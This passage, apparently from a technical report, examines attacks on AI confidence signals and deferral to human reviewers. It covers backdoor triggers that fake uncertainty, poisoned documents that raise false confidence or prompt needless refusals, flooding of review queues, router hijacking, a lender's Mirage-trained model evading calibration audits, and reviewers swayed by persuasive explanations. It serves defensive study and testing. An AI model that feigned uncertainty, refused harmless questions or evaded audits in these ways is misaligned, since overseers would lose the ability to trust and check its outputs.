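An opponent can shift token probabilities by tampering with the model before the overseer starts using it. A hidden trigger is a feature of the input that switches on behaviour the opponent has trained into the model. *Uncertainty is Fragile* (Zeng, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used triggers to make a model's answers to multiple-choice questions look falsely uncertain. When the trigger was present, the model was meant to keep its top answer but spread the probability almost evenly over all the options. The questions had six options, so a nearly even spread leaves the top answer with about 17%, and almost any confidence cut-off would send it to review.

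Zeng and colleagues trained four models of 7 to 34 billion parameters on 2,000 questions. The simplest trigger raised uncertainty on every test question for three of the models and on 97.2% for the fourth. But the researchers counted any increase as a success, so these rates don't show how large the increases were. The attack also worked on medical questions that it hadn't been trained on, although its success rate on one model, Mistral-7B, was only 57.2%.

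Defending Mistral-7B proved difficult. Further training on clean questions left the attack's success rate at 100%, and deleting words that looked out of place left it at 98%. Removing the fifth of the model's parameters closest to zero reduced it to 76.8%. The work covers only multiple-choice questions, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty is harder to define when a model writes freely.

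Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor trigger. As *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) explains, the model behaves normally without the trigger, so a tester would have to guess it. A good calibration score on questions without the trigger therefore can't rule out a backdoor.

Triggers might also create false confidence, but there is less evidence for this. *AutoBackdoor* (2025) describes models trained to assert a chosen falsehood when a trigger appears. With 100 poisoned training examples, the attack succeeded in 95% of cases on Llama 3.1, 100% on Mistral and 44% on Qwen 2.5. The researchers wanted the falsehood to sound confident, but they measured how often it appeared and how well the text read, not the model's confidence in it.

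### What poisoned documents do to confidence

An opponent who plants a document doesn't need access to the model. In *When Context Bites*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the same questions with clean and poisoned documents. The questions came from the 2Wiki collection and require facts from more than one document. The model read five Wikipedia documents in the clean version, two of which were replaced with planted ones in the poisoned version. The researchers had the model answer each question ten times.

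With the planted documents, the model gave its words higher average probability, and its ten answers were more alike. An overseer watching for low probability or disagreement among answers would have trusted the poisoned answers more than the clean ones. But this part of the study covers one small model and one question set, and Ren and colleagues show the differences in a chart without giving numbers.

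Planted documents may also raise confidence because they usually state their answer outright, while the model has to combine several facts to answer from the Wikipedia documents. Two true documents that stated the right answer just as plainly might have raised confidence as much, but the study didn't test this, nor did it test irrelevant documents. It therefore shows that planted documents can produce confident answers, but not that false evidence raises confidence more than equally direct true evidence.

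Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, used a better control. They gave two models of about 8 billion parameters one passage containing the right answer, then added two more that were either irrelevant, related but unhelpful, or in support of a wrong answer. The passages supporting a wrong answer damaged calibration most, raising expected calibration error by 32% for one model and 35% for the other, but average stated confidence stayed about the same. The irrelevant passages raised confidence.

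These results can fit with those of Ren and colleagues, because the two studies used different baselines. Liu and colleagues compared the poisoned answers with answers from a passage known to contain the right answer, when confidence may already have been high. The Wikipedia documents in Ren and colleagues' study were not guaranteed to contain the right answer. In both studies, the model may have been about as confident in a false document as in a true one.

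A model's wording may give no better warning. In the test on building rules described earlier, poisoning cut accuracy by 21.6 points, but the share of strongly assertive answers fell by only 4.3, according to *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge*.

### Confident errors on web pages

The most detailed figures come from the browser tasks of Li and colleagues, described earlier, in which a decision model had to click the right answer to a calculation. In one version of the page, the misleading comment contained a false result. In the other, it misstated what the numbers or symbols meant, which the researchers call evidence poisoning.

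Under evidence poisoning, Jev 1.13 was right on 36.60% of the tasks but reported a mean confidence of 75.99%. The other models varied:

| Model | Clean page: accuracy / confidence | False result: accuracy / confidence | False evidence: accuracy / confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 95% / 93% | 37% / 83% | 37% / 76% |
| Jev 1.14 | 96% / 95% | 80% / 86% | 27% / 80% |
| Luna Decisions | 79% / 77% | 34% / 79% | 45% / 55% |
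| Microsoft Decision-1 | 94% / 90% | 43% / 89% | 40% / 79% |

Jev 1.14 resisted false results much better than the previous version but did worse with false evidence. A tester who tried only false results would have seen an improvement and missed the greater weakness. Luna Decisions was the only model that became much less confident when given false evidence, but its confidence was still 10 points too high.

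Raising the cut-off made the accepted answers worse. These are the numbers for Jev 1.13:

| Page | Accepted at 80% confidence | Of these, wrong | Accepted at 95% confidence | Of these, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1,251 | 9 | 1,091 | 2 |
| False result | 924 | 696 | 484 | 464 |
| False evidence | 700 | 586 | 350 | 317 |

With false evidence, the stricter cut-off removed 46% of the accepted errors but 71% of the accepted right answers, so the error rate among accepted answers rose from 84% to 91%. Jev 1.13 was right on about 56% of the answers with confidence below 80%, but only 16% of those at or above it. An overseer who reviewed only low-confidence answers on these pages would have checked the more reliable group.

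A stricter cut-off can still help if poisoned pages are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 pages contain false evidence and Jev 1.13 performs as it did in the test. A cut-off of 80% lets through about 62 errors on clean pages and 41 on poisoned ones. Raising the cut-off to 95% reduces these to about 14 and 22, but requires roughly 1,100 more reviews. Total errors fall, but the share from poisoned pages rises from 40% to 61%.

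Jev 1.13's confidence seems to have reflected how easy the calculation was rather than whether it had the right inputs, which may explain why its wrong answers scored so high. Among tasks it had got right on clean pages, false evidence produced a wrong answer with at least 80% confidence in 66% of the easiest tasks and 11% of the hardest. On easy tasks the model could do the calculation reliably, but the false evidence had misled it about what the numbers meant.

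All the tasks were artificial calculations with a single click, and the page always contained enough information to find the right answer. An opponent who could also change the records would be harder to resist. The results also may not apply to models that reason before answering. On 48 of the tasks, GPT-6 Luna with a short reasoning step got 95.83% of the poisoned pages right, compared with 38.54% for Luna Decisions, which uses the same base model without written reasoning. Reasoning may explain only about half of that difference, because GPT-6 Luna got 68.75% right even with reasoning turned off. This comparison measured accuracy, so it doesn't show whether reasoning also makes confidence more reliable.

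### Why asking again does not help

An overseer might hope that a planted answer would be unstable and that asking the question several times would expose it. But each time the model answers, it reads the same planted documents. If it gives answer a with probability p when it reads documents D, the share of n repeated answers that say a is an estimate of

p = P(a | question, D).

The typical error of that estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n), so more repetitions make it more precise. They can't show whether D is true, because D is the same in every repetition. Agreement among the answers therefore measures how strongly the documents lead the model to one answer.

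Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time when its documents are sound, and various other answers the rest of the time. When an adversary has planted documents, the model gives the false answer 95% of the time. An overseer who accepts an answer only when all ten sampled answers agree will accept the right answer on 0.6% of questions with sound documents (0.6¹⁰) and the false answer on 60% of questions with planted ones (0.95¹⁰). In this example, a stricter agreement rule favours the adversary more.

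Grouping answers by meaning leaves the problem in place. Semantic entropy, a common measure of disagreement, puts answers that mean the same thing into one group and calculates

H = −Σ p_c ln p_c,

where p_c is the share of answers in group c. Ten answers that agree give an entropy of zero whether they are right or wrong. An even split between two answers gives 0.69.

Even without an adversary, semantic entropy does little to expose the common misconceptions mentioned earlier. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a test on TruthfulQA with five answers to each question. Mean entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, but the overlap was so large that the AUROC was only 0.58. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) points out that repeated sampling is better suited to arbitrary errors, which vary from one attempt to the next.

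Methods that rely on agreement between answers must assume that agreement is a sign of correctness. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026) explicitly assumes that the majority answer is more likely to be correct when semantic entropy is lower. This may be reasonable for ordinary questions, but an adversary can make the assumption fail by planting false documents that agree with each other.

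Changing what the model reads can be more informative than asking again. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) compared alarms that signal when not to trust a model's choice among several options, each set to go off on 5% of clean development cases. An alarm based on low top probability flagged 7 to 45% of the cases it was meant to catch. Another alarm measured how far the model's probabilities shifted when the options' names were deleted from the text. It flagged 67 to 69%, with false alarms on 6 to 8% of clean cases.

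Deleting one sentence at a time flagged only 4 to 27%, possibly because removing one sentence changes little when several support the same answer. An overseer who removes documents one at a time could have the same problem if an opponent has planted two.

### Comparing clean, irrelevant and poisoned documents

A tester can measure how planted documents affect confidence by changing only part of what the model reads. For each question, the model gets five documents. Three stay the same throughout, and one of those contains the right answer. The tester fills the other two places in three ways:

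- clean: two true documents that state the right answer plainly
- irrelevant: two documents on unrelated subjects
- poisoned: two false documents that state a wrong answer just as plainly

All the added documents should be about the same length, and the tester should shuffle the five so that position doesn't affect the result. The clean set shows how confident the model becomes when it reads true, direct evidence. The irrelevant set shows the effect of extra text alone, which matters because Liu and colleagues found that irrelevant passages could raise confidence.

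One of the three fixed documents also needs to contain the right answer. When a model has only unhelpful documents, its accuracy generally falls and its confidence becomes more spread out, according to *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025). If the irrelevant set contained no sound document, the tester couldn't tell whether the extra text or the missing answer had changed the model's confidence.

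The tester should record the stated percentage, the token probability of the answer, and the agreement among ten answers, because the three signals may react differently. Suppose one of them gives these results:

| | Clean | Irrelevant | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 88% | 45% |
| Mean confidence | 93% | 85% | 92% |
| Confidence minus accuracy | −2 points | −3 points | +47 points |

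Compared with the irrelevant set, the false documents raised confidence by 7 points while accuracy fell by 43. Comparing only the clean and poisoned sets would hide this increase, because confidence was almost the same on both. Direct evidence raises confidence by almost the same amount whether it is true or false. A useful signal would fall well below 85% on the poisoned set, because two documents there contradict a third.

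As in the image tests, the tester should also fix the cut-off on separate clean questions and count the wrong answers that exceed it in each set. The AUROC within the poisoned set shows whether confidence still separates the answers that the attack changed from those it didn't. With 400 questions, the 95% margin of error on accuracy is at most about 5 percentage points. If the model gets 220 of the poisoned questions wrong, the margin on the share of those errors that exceed the cut-off is just under 7 percentage points.

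Tests should count refusals separately from confident errors. In the study of building rules, some defences stopped nearly all the planted answers by refusing 69 to 80% of the poisoned questions, and they lowered accuracy on clean questions by up to 74 points. A tester who counted only confident errors would rate such a system highly, even though an opponent could use it to create false doubt.

The tester should run the poisoned set with one planted document as well as two. In the same study, the system found the planted text every time, even with only one passage, but the attack succeeded more often with more passages. Separate sets with false conclusions and false premises are also worth running, since Jev 1.14 resisted one much better than the other.

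Because the tester gives the documents to the model, the results show what happens after the system has retrieved a planted document. If half of the poisoned questions lead to an accepted error, but the system would retrieve the planted documents for only a fifth of the questions the opponent targets, about 10% of the targeted questions would end in an accepted error. A separate test can measure the retrieval rate, and the tester should repeat it whenever the document collection or the search method changes.

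## Checking whether reported doubt is real

Tests can show how far an attack could move a confidence signal, but an overseer who sees a low score on a live system still has to decide whether to believe it. A falsely low score is a safe error only while human reviewers can keep up with the cases they need to check.

### How a full queue lets errors through

Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases a day and defers 500 of them to reviewers, who can check 600. If an opponent pushes 300 good cases below the confidence cut-off, the queue grows to 800, and the reviewers have to rush or leave 200 cases unchecked. The backlog also outlasts the attack. On a normal day the reviewers have room for only 100 extra cases, so they need two days to clear 200 cases and ten days to clear the 1,000 left by a five-day attack.

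The opponent needn't understand the cases. Ledda and colleagues describe an attacker with no medical knowledge who raises the uncertainty attached to every patient's data, so that a hospital orders more analysis than it needs. Lykouris and Weng (2024) point out in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* that the capacity of human moderators varies over time. An opponent could therefore make the overload worse by waiting for a day when few are working.

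An overseer may try to clear the queue by lowering the confidence cut-off, say from 98% to 90%. Of the 500 honest deferrals, 200 have confidence between 90% and 98%, and 95% of those are right. The other 300 score below 90%, as do the 300 good cases that the opponent has pushed down. The lower cut-off brings the queue back to 600, but 200 doubtful cases a day now pass unchecked, about 10 of them wrong, and reviewers spend half their time on the cases the opponent pushed down.

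The lower cut-off also makes false confidence easier to create. To get a wrong answer with 60% confidence past a 98% cut-off, an opponent has to multiply the answer's reported odds of being correct by about 33. With a 90% cut-off, multiplying them by 6 is enough. An opponent can therefore use false doubt to weaken the check, then use false confidence to get wrong answers past it.

Lowering the cut-off isn't necessarily a mistake by the overseer. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, worked out the cheapest policy for deferring to busy experts. If c is the cost of a wrong answer and M(b) is the cost of adding a case to a queue of b cases, including the delay to later ones, the best cut-off is

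1 − M(b)/c.

M(b) rises as the queue grows, so the cut-off falls, and a full queue makes deferral impossible. In the experiments by Saketos and colleagues, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting case. The queue holds eight cases, and the experts finish one in 35% of rounds. With these numbers, the cut-off for the last round is about 69% when the queue is empty and 9% when seven cases are waiting. The researchers don't consider an opponent, but one who filled this queue would make even the best policy accept answers that are probably wrong.

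False doubt can also mislead an overseer who learns from the reviews. Suppose the overseer sends answers to reviewers unless at least 69% of past answers at the same confidence level were right. Reviewers have checked 500 answers at one level and found 60% right, so the overseer keeps sending them for review. If an opponent adds 300 good answers at that level, the reviewers will find about 75% right overall, and the overseer will start accepting them all. Nobody reviews accepted answers, so the opponent can then stop adding good ones, and the overseer will go on accepting answers of which 40% are wrong. Saketos and colleagues propose a learning method that uses the lowest accuracy consistent with the reviews so far. This protects against an unlucky small sample, but not against a large one that an opponent has filled with good answers.

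An opponent can also tamper with a system before it goes into use so that it later defers too often. In *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) studied certifiers, programs that try to prove that no small change to an input could alter a network's answer. When the proof fails, the system defers. They added a small white patch and a random label to some training images, equal in number to 1% of the originals. In one test on handwritten digits, the certifier certified 92% of images with the patch before the poisoning and only 16% after it, while its rate on ordinary images stayed at about 92%.

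Lorenz and colleagues describe an app store that scans submissions for malware. An attacker hides the trigger in a code library that many apps use, so all those apps need manual review. The store could send them to a simpler program instead, but the results would be less accurate. If the main model is right 95% of the time and the simpler program 70%, raising the share of cases sent to the simpler program from 8% to 84% would lower overall accuracy from 93% to 74%.

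### Sending cases to the wrong expert

Some systems use a router, a program that scores the system's own model and several other experts on each case, then sends the case to the highest scorer. In *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) attacked the router by making small changes to its input. Their untargeted attack sends each case to any expert likely to do badly on it. Their targeted attack sends cases to one chosen expert, such as the attacker's business partner, who earns a fee per case.

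Montreuil and colleagues tested both attacks on CIFAR-100, with a model that was right 61% of the time and three simulated experts who were right 54%, 45% and 6% of the time. The experts had different specialities, so good routing could beat the model alone. The table gives the whole system's accuracy with an ordinary router and with SARD, the defence the researchers propose.

| Router | No attack | Untargeted | Towards expert 1 | Towards expert 2 | Towards expert 3 |
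|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.8% | 17.2% | 54.4% | 45.4% | 13.4% |
| SARD | 67.0% | 49.8% | 62.4% | 62.1% | 64.8% |

When attacks on the ordinary router targeted expert 1 or expert 2, the system's accuracy almost exactly matched that expert's own, which suggests that nearly every case went to the chosen expert. If the cases that escaped the attack targeting expert 3 were answered as accurately as usual, expert 3 received about 89% of all cases, which would be 8,900 a day in a system that handles 10,000. Montreuil and colleagues name overloading as a danger, but they measured only answer quality.

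The untargeted attack did more damage than sending every case to expert 1 or 2 because it used knowledge of who would be wrong on each case, which requires the attacker to have the right answers. The targeted attack requires only the router and the name of an expert, so it is more realistic.

SARD trains the router with a penalty for sensitivity. For each training case, a program searches for the small change that most alters the differences between the experts' scores, and the penalty grows with the size of that alteration. A guarantee limits how far the resulting router can fall short. Suppose the model's average loss is within ε₀ of the best possible, and the router's training loss is within ε₁ of its own best. Then, for the loss function used in the experiments,

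worst-case loss − lowest attainable worst-case loss ≤ ε₀ + 0.69 ε₁.

If ε₀ is 0.01 and ε₁ is 0.03, the system performs within about 0.03 of the best it could do under attack. The result assumes very flexible families of models and routers, and covers only changes within the perturbation budget. Even the best attainable performance under attack may be poor.

The experiments raise that concern. Under the untargeted attack, SARD scored 49.8%, below the 61% the model would have achieved with no router. On a task of finding objects in photographs, the untargeted attack cut the ordinary system's score from 44.4 to 9.7 and SARD's from 43.9 to 39.0, slightly below the 39.5 the model scored alone. In both tests, the defence prevented most of the loss, but the attacks still removed most or all of the benefit of having experts. SARD did better at predicting house prices, where its typical error stayed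 at 0.17 to 0.18 under every attack, while the ordinary router's rose from 0.17 to as much as 0.41.

Whether to use SARD therefore depends on how often attacks occur. On the CIFAR-100 figures, the ordinary router is most accurate if an opponent alters fewer than about 15% of cases with the untargeted attack. SARD is best between 15% and 35%, and above 35% the overseer would do better never to defer. This comparison assumes the opponent can't also fool the model. Montreuil and colleagues didn't test attacks on the model or the experts.

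### When the owner creates the doubt

The dishonest lender described earlier, from *Confidential Guardian*, instead aims to show regulators few outright refusals. It puts the "uncertain" applicants through long reviews or imposes demanding requirements until they give up.

The paper proves that the owner of almost any standard neural network can do this. The owner chooses a region of inputs by setting limits on some features, such as age and credit score. They then add neurons that activate only when an input lies inside those limits and whose output adds fixed amounts to the network's raw scores. Suppose an applicant's raw scores for three classes are 4, 0 and 0, which gives the first class 96% confidence. Adding 3.5 to each of the other two scores lowers that confidence to 45% without changing the answer. Outside the region the network behaves as before, except in a transition at the edge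 that the owner can make as thin as they like.

Building a network this way is cumbersome, so the researchers developed a training method called Mirage. Outside the chosen region, the model trains normally. Inside it, the training target gives every class nearly the same probability, with a little extra for the right one. With C classes, the right answer's target is

ε + (1 − ε)/C,

and each wrong answer's target is (1 − ε)/C. With 20 classes and ε = 0.15, the right answer should get about 19% and every other answer about 4%. The extra 15 points keep the right answer on top, so a regulator who checks accuracy finds nothing wrong.

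The experiments targeted one group in each of several datasets. The last column gives the gap between accuracy and confidence at the level where Mirage placed the group:

| Task | Targeted group | Share of data | Group accuracy before | Group accuracy after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects (CIFAR-100) | Willow trees | 1.0% | 92.0% | 92.2% | 58 points |
| Estimating age from faces | White men | 22.9% | 61.7% | 61.8% | 33 points |
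| Predicting loan repayment | Under-35s with low credit scores seeking home improvement loans | 2.2% | 93.6% | 93.7% | 11 points |
| Predicting income | Married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 76.3% | 76.3% | 9 points |

Accuracy barely changed in any group. But when the researchers set ε to zero, so that the right answer got no extra probability, accuracy on willow trees fell to 6%, low enough for an ordinary accuracy check to have caught the owner.

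Overall calibration error is a poor way to detect a small group of cases whose confidence has been changed. Changing the confidence of 1% of cases, while leaving the answers alone, can move that error by at most 2 percentage points. On CIFAR-100 it rose from 6.6% to 18.2% after retraining, so the retraining must have disturbed the model's confidence in other cases too. A more careful owner could leave less evidence.

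### How the audit works

The auditor looks for a group of cases whose confidence is much lower than their accuracy. The lender doesn't want to hand over its model, and the auditor can't trust numbers that the lender simply reports. Confidential Guardian resolves this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets one party show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The audit has five steps:

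1. The auditor publishes reference cases with known answers, a number of confidence bins and a tolerance.
2. The lender commits to its model, which keeps the model secret but prevents the lender from swapping it during the audit.
3. For each reference case, the lender proves that the committed model produced the class probabilities, which also stay hidden.
4. The lender proves which bin each case belongs in and updates three hidden totals for that bin: the number of cases, the sum of their confidence scores and the number of right answers.
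5. The lender proves whether accuracy and average confidence differ by less than the tolerance in every bin, and the auditor learns only whether the model passed.

Suppose one bin holds 1,000 cases, their confidence scores add up to 600, and the model gets 710 right. The gap is 11 percentage points, so the model fails if the tolerance is 3 points. The lender can't make the model pass by lying about the scores or the arithmetic, because the proof would then fail verification.

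The time an audit takes depends on the size of the model. Auditing the loan model took 0.42 seconds per case on a laptop, so its 9,000 reference cases would take about an hour. For the much larger network that estimated ages, the researchers put the time at 333 seconds per case, or about 18 days for its 4,741 cases.

The tolerance has to allow for chance. The paper suggests that auditors might accept an overall calibration error of 1 to 3 percentage points, because even honest models are rarely calibrated perfectly. The error varies more within a single bin. For example, with only 100 cases in a bin at 60% confidence, a perfectly calibrated model would miss a 3-point tolerance about half the time. The auditor needs about 1,000 cases in the bin to reduce that risk to 5%.

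A failed audit also doesn't show why a model is miscalibrated. This can happen by accident, so the paper treats failure as a reason to investigate further. An auditor who took failure as proof of discrimination would accuse some honest lenders.

### What the audit would miss

The audit depends most on its reference cases. If none of them come from the targeted group, the audit can detect almost nothing, and in the paper's tests detection became less reliable as the researchers removed more of that group. The protocol can also run on data that the lender supplies. This costs less but requires trusting the lender to choose representative cases, and a dishonest lender would leave out the people it was turning away.

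Genuinely uncertain cases in the same bin can hide part of the gap between confidence and accuracy. Mirage aimed to give the loan applicants about 60% confidence, and the model was right for 94% of them, a gap of 34 points. The measured gap was only 11 points, probably because the bin also included applicants whose predictions were genuinely uncertain. Errors can even cancel out completely. If the model is right for 95 of 100 people in a bin and for 25 of another 100, its average accuracy is 60%, so 60% confidence looks perfect.

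Auditors can reduce both problems by deliberately choosing reference cases from each group and testing the groups separately. A random sample of 1,000 loan applications would include only about 22 from the targeted group, but an auditor who selects cases directly from that group may need only 20. If the reported 60% confidence were honest, about 12 of the 20 answers should be right, and the chance of 18 or more being right would be only 0.4%. An auditor who tested 100 groups this way would have about a 30% chance of at least one false alarm, so any suspicious group should be tested again on new cases.

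The owner can also lower the targeted group's confidence by a smaller amount. On the loan data, raising ε from 0.2 to 0.8 cut the gap from 11 points to 4. The weaker attack was less useful because the group's confidence scores overlapped much more with everyone else's, so no cut-off could separate the two cleanly. An owner might still accept that if they were willing to catch some other applicants as well, or to let some of the targeted ones through.

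The audit would miss other kinds of unfairness, where the model's confidence still matches its accuracy. A lender could give the model less information about one group, so that accuracy and confidence fell together. The lender could also apply a stricter cut-off to some applicants without changing the confidence scores. Unless the lender also proves that its everyday decisions come from the committed model, it could show the auditor one model and use another on customers.

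The audit gives little protection against outsiders. An attacker who alters images or plants documents after deployment does not change the reference cases, and a hidden trigger has no effect during the audit unless a reference case contains it. Overseers need evidence from live cases to detect these attacks.

### Signs of induced doubt

Deferral supplies some of that evidence, because reviewers find the right answers to deferred cases. Nobody normally checks accepted cases, so false doubt should be easier to discover than false confidence. The clearest sign of false doubt is accuracy far above stated confidence in one part of the queue. Suppose the 600 lowest-scoring cases in the first example have an average confidence of 70%. The 300 honest ones are right 70% of the time, and the 300 manipulated ones are almost always right. Accuracy for the whole group is about 15 points above confidence,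 which an overseer might dismiss as ordinary caution. If the manipulated cases all came from one source, separating the results by source would show a gap of almost 30 points for that source and none for the others.

This check works only if the reviewed cases are typical of the queue. When reviewers can't check everything, the overseer should have them pick at least some cases at random from each source. If they always start with the lowest scores, an opponent can control which cases they see by manipulating the scores. The overseer should also rule out innocent causes of a gap, such as a model update or a change in the kinds of cases coming in. An update is likely to affect many sources at once, so a gap in only one source is more suspicious.

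Confidence scores that cluster around one value are a weaker sign that doubt is faked. Mirage produced such clusters because it trained the model towards a fixed target. An adversary could avoid them by giving each case a different target, as in the random confidence attack on image classifiers.

Another test is to change what the system reads. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that made language models, including GPT-5.2, refuse harmless questions by planting documents that made the questions look dangerous or forbidden. For a question about someone's identity, the document could be a fake court order restricting disclosure. The documents contained no instruction to refuse, so a filter that looks for planted instructions may miss them. An overseer who saw only a reply such as "I cannot answer this" couldn't tell whether the model lacked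 information or was reacting to a false risk.

An overseer can test whether a suspicious document caused a model's doubt by removing the document and asking again. If the model then answers confidently and correctly, the document caused the doubt. But a true document can also give a model good reason to hesitate, so someone still has to check whether its contents are accurate.

Comparing accuracy with confidence does not reveal an attack that makes the system wrong as well as unsure. In the test on handwritten digits, the poisoned network classified only 31% of the images with the white patch correctly, although people could still read them easily. Reviewers of such cases would find plenty of real errors and conclude that the system was right to defer. To detect the attack, the overseer would have to notice that one source was suddenly producing far more deferrals than before, or that the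 system was failing on cases its reviewers found easy.

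## Measuring how people respond to manipulated confidence and explanations

A reviewer usually sees an answer and an explanation along with the confidence score, and an adversary can tamper with the explanation alone. Suppose a system reports an accurate confidence score of 60%, but an adversary adds a journal citation and a precise statistic to the explanation. The reviewer may then accept the answer as if it were almost certain. Testing the score would not reveal this problem because the score is accurate, so the overseer has to test how reviewers respond to what they see.

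### Measuring reliance

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice. The opposite mistake, under-reliance, means rejecting right advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures both using only cases in which the person's first answer differs from the AI's:

over-reliance rate = switches to the AI's answer when it is wrong / all such cases in which the AI is wrong

rejection rate = refusals to switch when the AI is right / all such cases in which the AI is right

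For example, suppose a reviewer initially disagrees with the AI in 100 cases, and the AI is wrong in 40 of them. If the reviewer switches to the AI's answer in 10 of those 40 cases, they wrongly switch 25% of the time. If they switch in 45 of the other 60, they wrongly keep their own answer in the remaining 15, which is also 25%. Cases where the reviewer initially agreed with the AI can't be used to measure either rate, because there was no different answer to switch to.

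Accuracy can't replace these rates. A reviewer who accepts everything from an AI that is right 90% of the time will be right 90% of the time, but will have an over-reliance rate of 100%. Asking reviewers how much they trust the system doesn't work either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and concluded that trust ratings don't show whether people follow advice at the right times. In 20 of the studies, people answered, saw the AI's advice, and could then revise their answer, which allows a tester to calculate both rates.

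### Wrong answers with convincing explanations

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, studied an attacker who leaves the question, the model and its answer alone and changes only the explanation. They varied four aspects of its framing:

| Aspect | Versions tested | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | What would have changed the answer, which features mattered, an analogy or example, step-by-step reasoning, a stated uncertainty, a change of perspective | A plain statement |
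| Evidence | Citations and statistics, an equation or proof | A general appeal to what the model has learned |
| Tone | Flattering, empathetic | Neutral |
| Presentation | Charts, tables or highlighting | Plain text |

A language model wrote the explanations for multiple-choice exam questions. The 205 participants came from a US university and an online job site. Each saw 40 questions with the AI's answer and explanation. The answer was right for 10 questions and wrong for 30, in random order. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

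The paper's main finding covers only the roughly 65% of ratings that participants based on the explanation. In those ratings, trust on a seven-point scale averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. When participants relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 4.47 and 5.76. Across all ratings, the gap was about 0.37 points, which is still small, so participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

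This doesn't prove that persuasive framing raised trust in wrong answers, because a plain explanation might have earned as much trust. The comparisons between framings are more useful. Citations and statistics earned more trust than the baseline in nearly every subject, while flattery and empathy earned less than a neutral tone in most. Fan and colleagues also ranked combinations of framings. In the top one, which used citations, a neutral tone and visual emphasis, participants trusted wrong answers 0.91 points more than right ones. But the exact ranking is unreliable, because there were 126 combinations and each received only about 65 ratings on average, about 16 of them for right answers.

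The difficulty and subject of the question made a large difference:

| Questions | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Hard | 4.73 | 4.53 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |

An overseer who tests reviewers only on easy cases would therefore underestimate the danger. Deferral makes this worse because it sends reviewers the cases that are hard for the system, many of which may also be hard for people.

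Younger participants and those with less formal education distinguished least between right and wrong answers. People aged 18 to 24 trusted wrong answers 0.14 points less than right ones, compared with 1.07 points less among the small group aged 65 and over. The gap was 0.19 points for people with little or no college education and 0.56 for those with a bachelor's degree.

Fan and colleagues also call people with high initial trust in AI especially vulnerable, but the evidence for this is mixed. These participants rated their trust in wrong answers relatively high, at 4.61, but they rated right answers at 5.78, a larger gap than for most participants. Whether they would accept more wrong answers depends on how much trust they need before acting on an answer.

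The experiment can't settle that, because it measured trust and participants didn't have to act on the answers. A reviewer who rates their trust in an answer 4 out of 7 might still approve it if checking it would take an hour. Most participants also weren't professionals in the subjects tested, and Fan and colleagues note that experts may respond differently.

### When the score is wrong

People can trust two systems equally and still treat their advice differently. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify the city in a photograph, then showed them an AI's answer and confidence and let them revise their answers. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

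Ratings of trust did not differ significantly between the groups, but decisions did. On the paper's measure, people who saw inflated scores misused wrong advice 13 percentage points more than people who saw calibrated scores, and people who saw lowered scores rejected right advice 10 points more. Advice improved people's accuracy by 11.9 points with calibrated scores, 7.2 with inflated scores and 6.5 with lowered ones. Shifting average confidence by only 10 points therefore removed about 40% of the advice's benefit.

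Only 26% of people who saw inflated scores recognised them as overconfident, and 29% of those who saw lowered scores recognised them as underconfident. In a second experiment, Li, Yang and colleagues told another 126 people how their AI was calibrated and gave them feedback on ten practice tasks. About three-quarters then correctly identified the miscalibration. Compared with the first experiment, people who saw inflated scores followed wrong advice about 10 points less often but rejected right advice 7 points more often, and the gain in accuracy barely changed. They had begun to distrust the answers as well as the scores, although the answers were as good as before.

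With more practice, people can learn to correct a score themselves. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, gave 200 people 50 chances to judge whether an AI was right, using only its reported confidence. The AI was right half the time, and participants learned the truth after every judgment. The table shows how often they judged correctly:

| AI's confidence | First ten judgments | Last ten judgments |
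|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with an equation. If c is the reported confidence and v is how likely the person thinks the AI is to be right, then

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c)).

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to differences in its confidence. In the overconfident condition, b fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while w rose from about 0.5 to 2.8. A person with those average values would have read a reported confidence of 60% as about 70% at the start and about 32% at the end.

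Reversed scores were much harder to correct, because w has to become negative. In that condition, 44% of participants got 60% or fewer of the last 20 judgments right, compared with less than 15% of participants in each of the other conditions. This matters because some attacks on image classifiers make wrong answers score higher than right ones.

Reviewers also have less to learn from in ordinary work. If a system is right 95% of the time, 50 cases contain only two or three errors, and reviewers may never find out how the cases turned out. An adversary who changes the confidence scores of only a few valuable cases leaves them no stable pattern to learn.

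### Cadets, civilians and wrong advice

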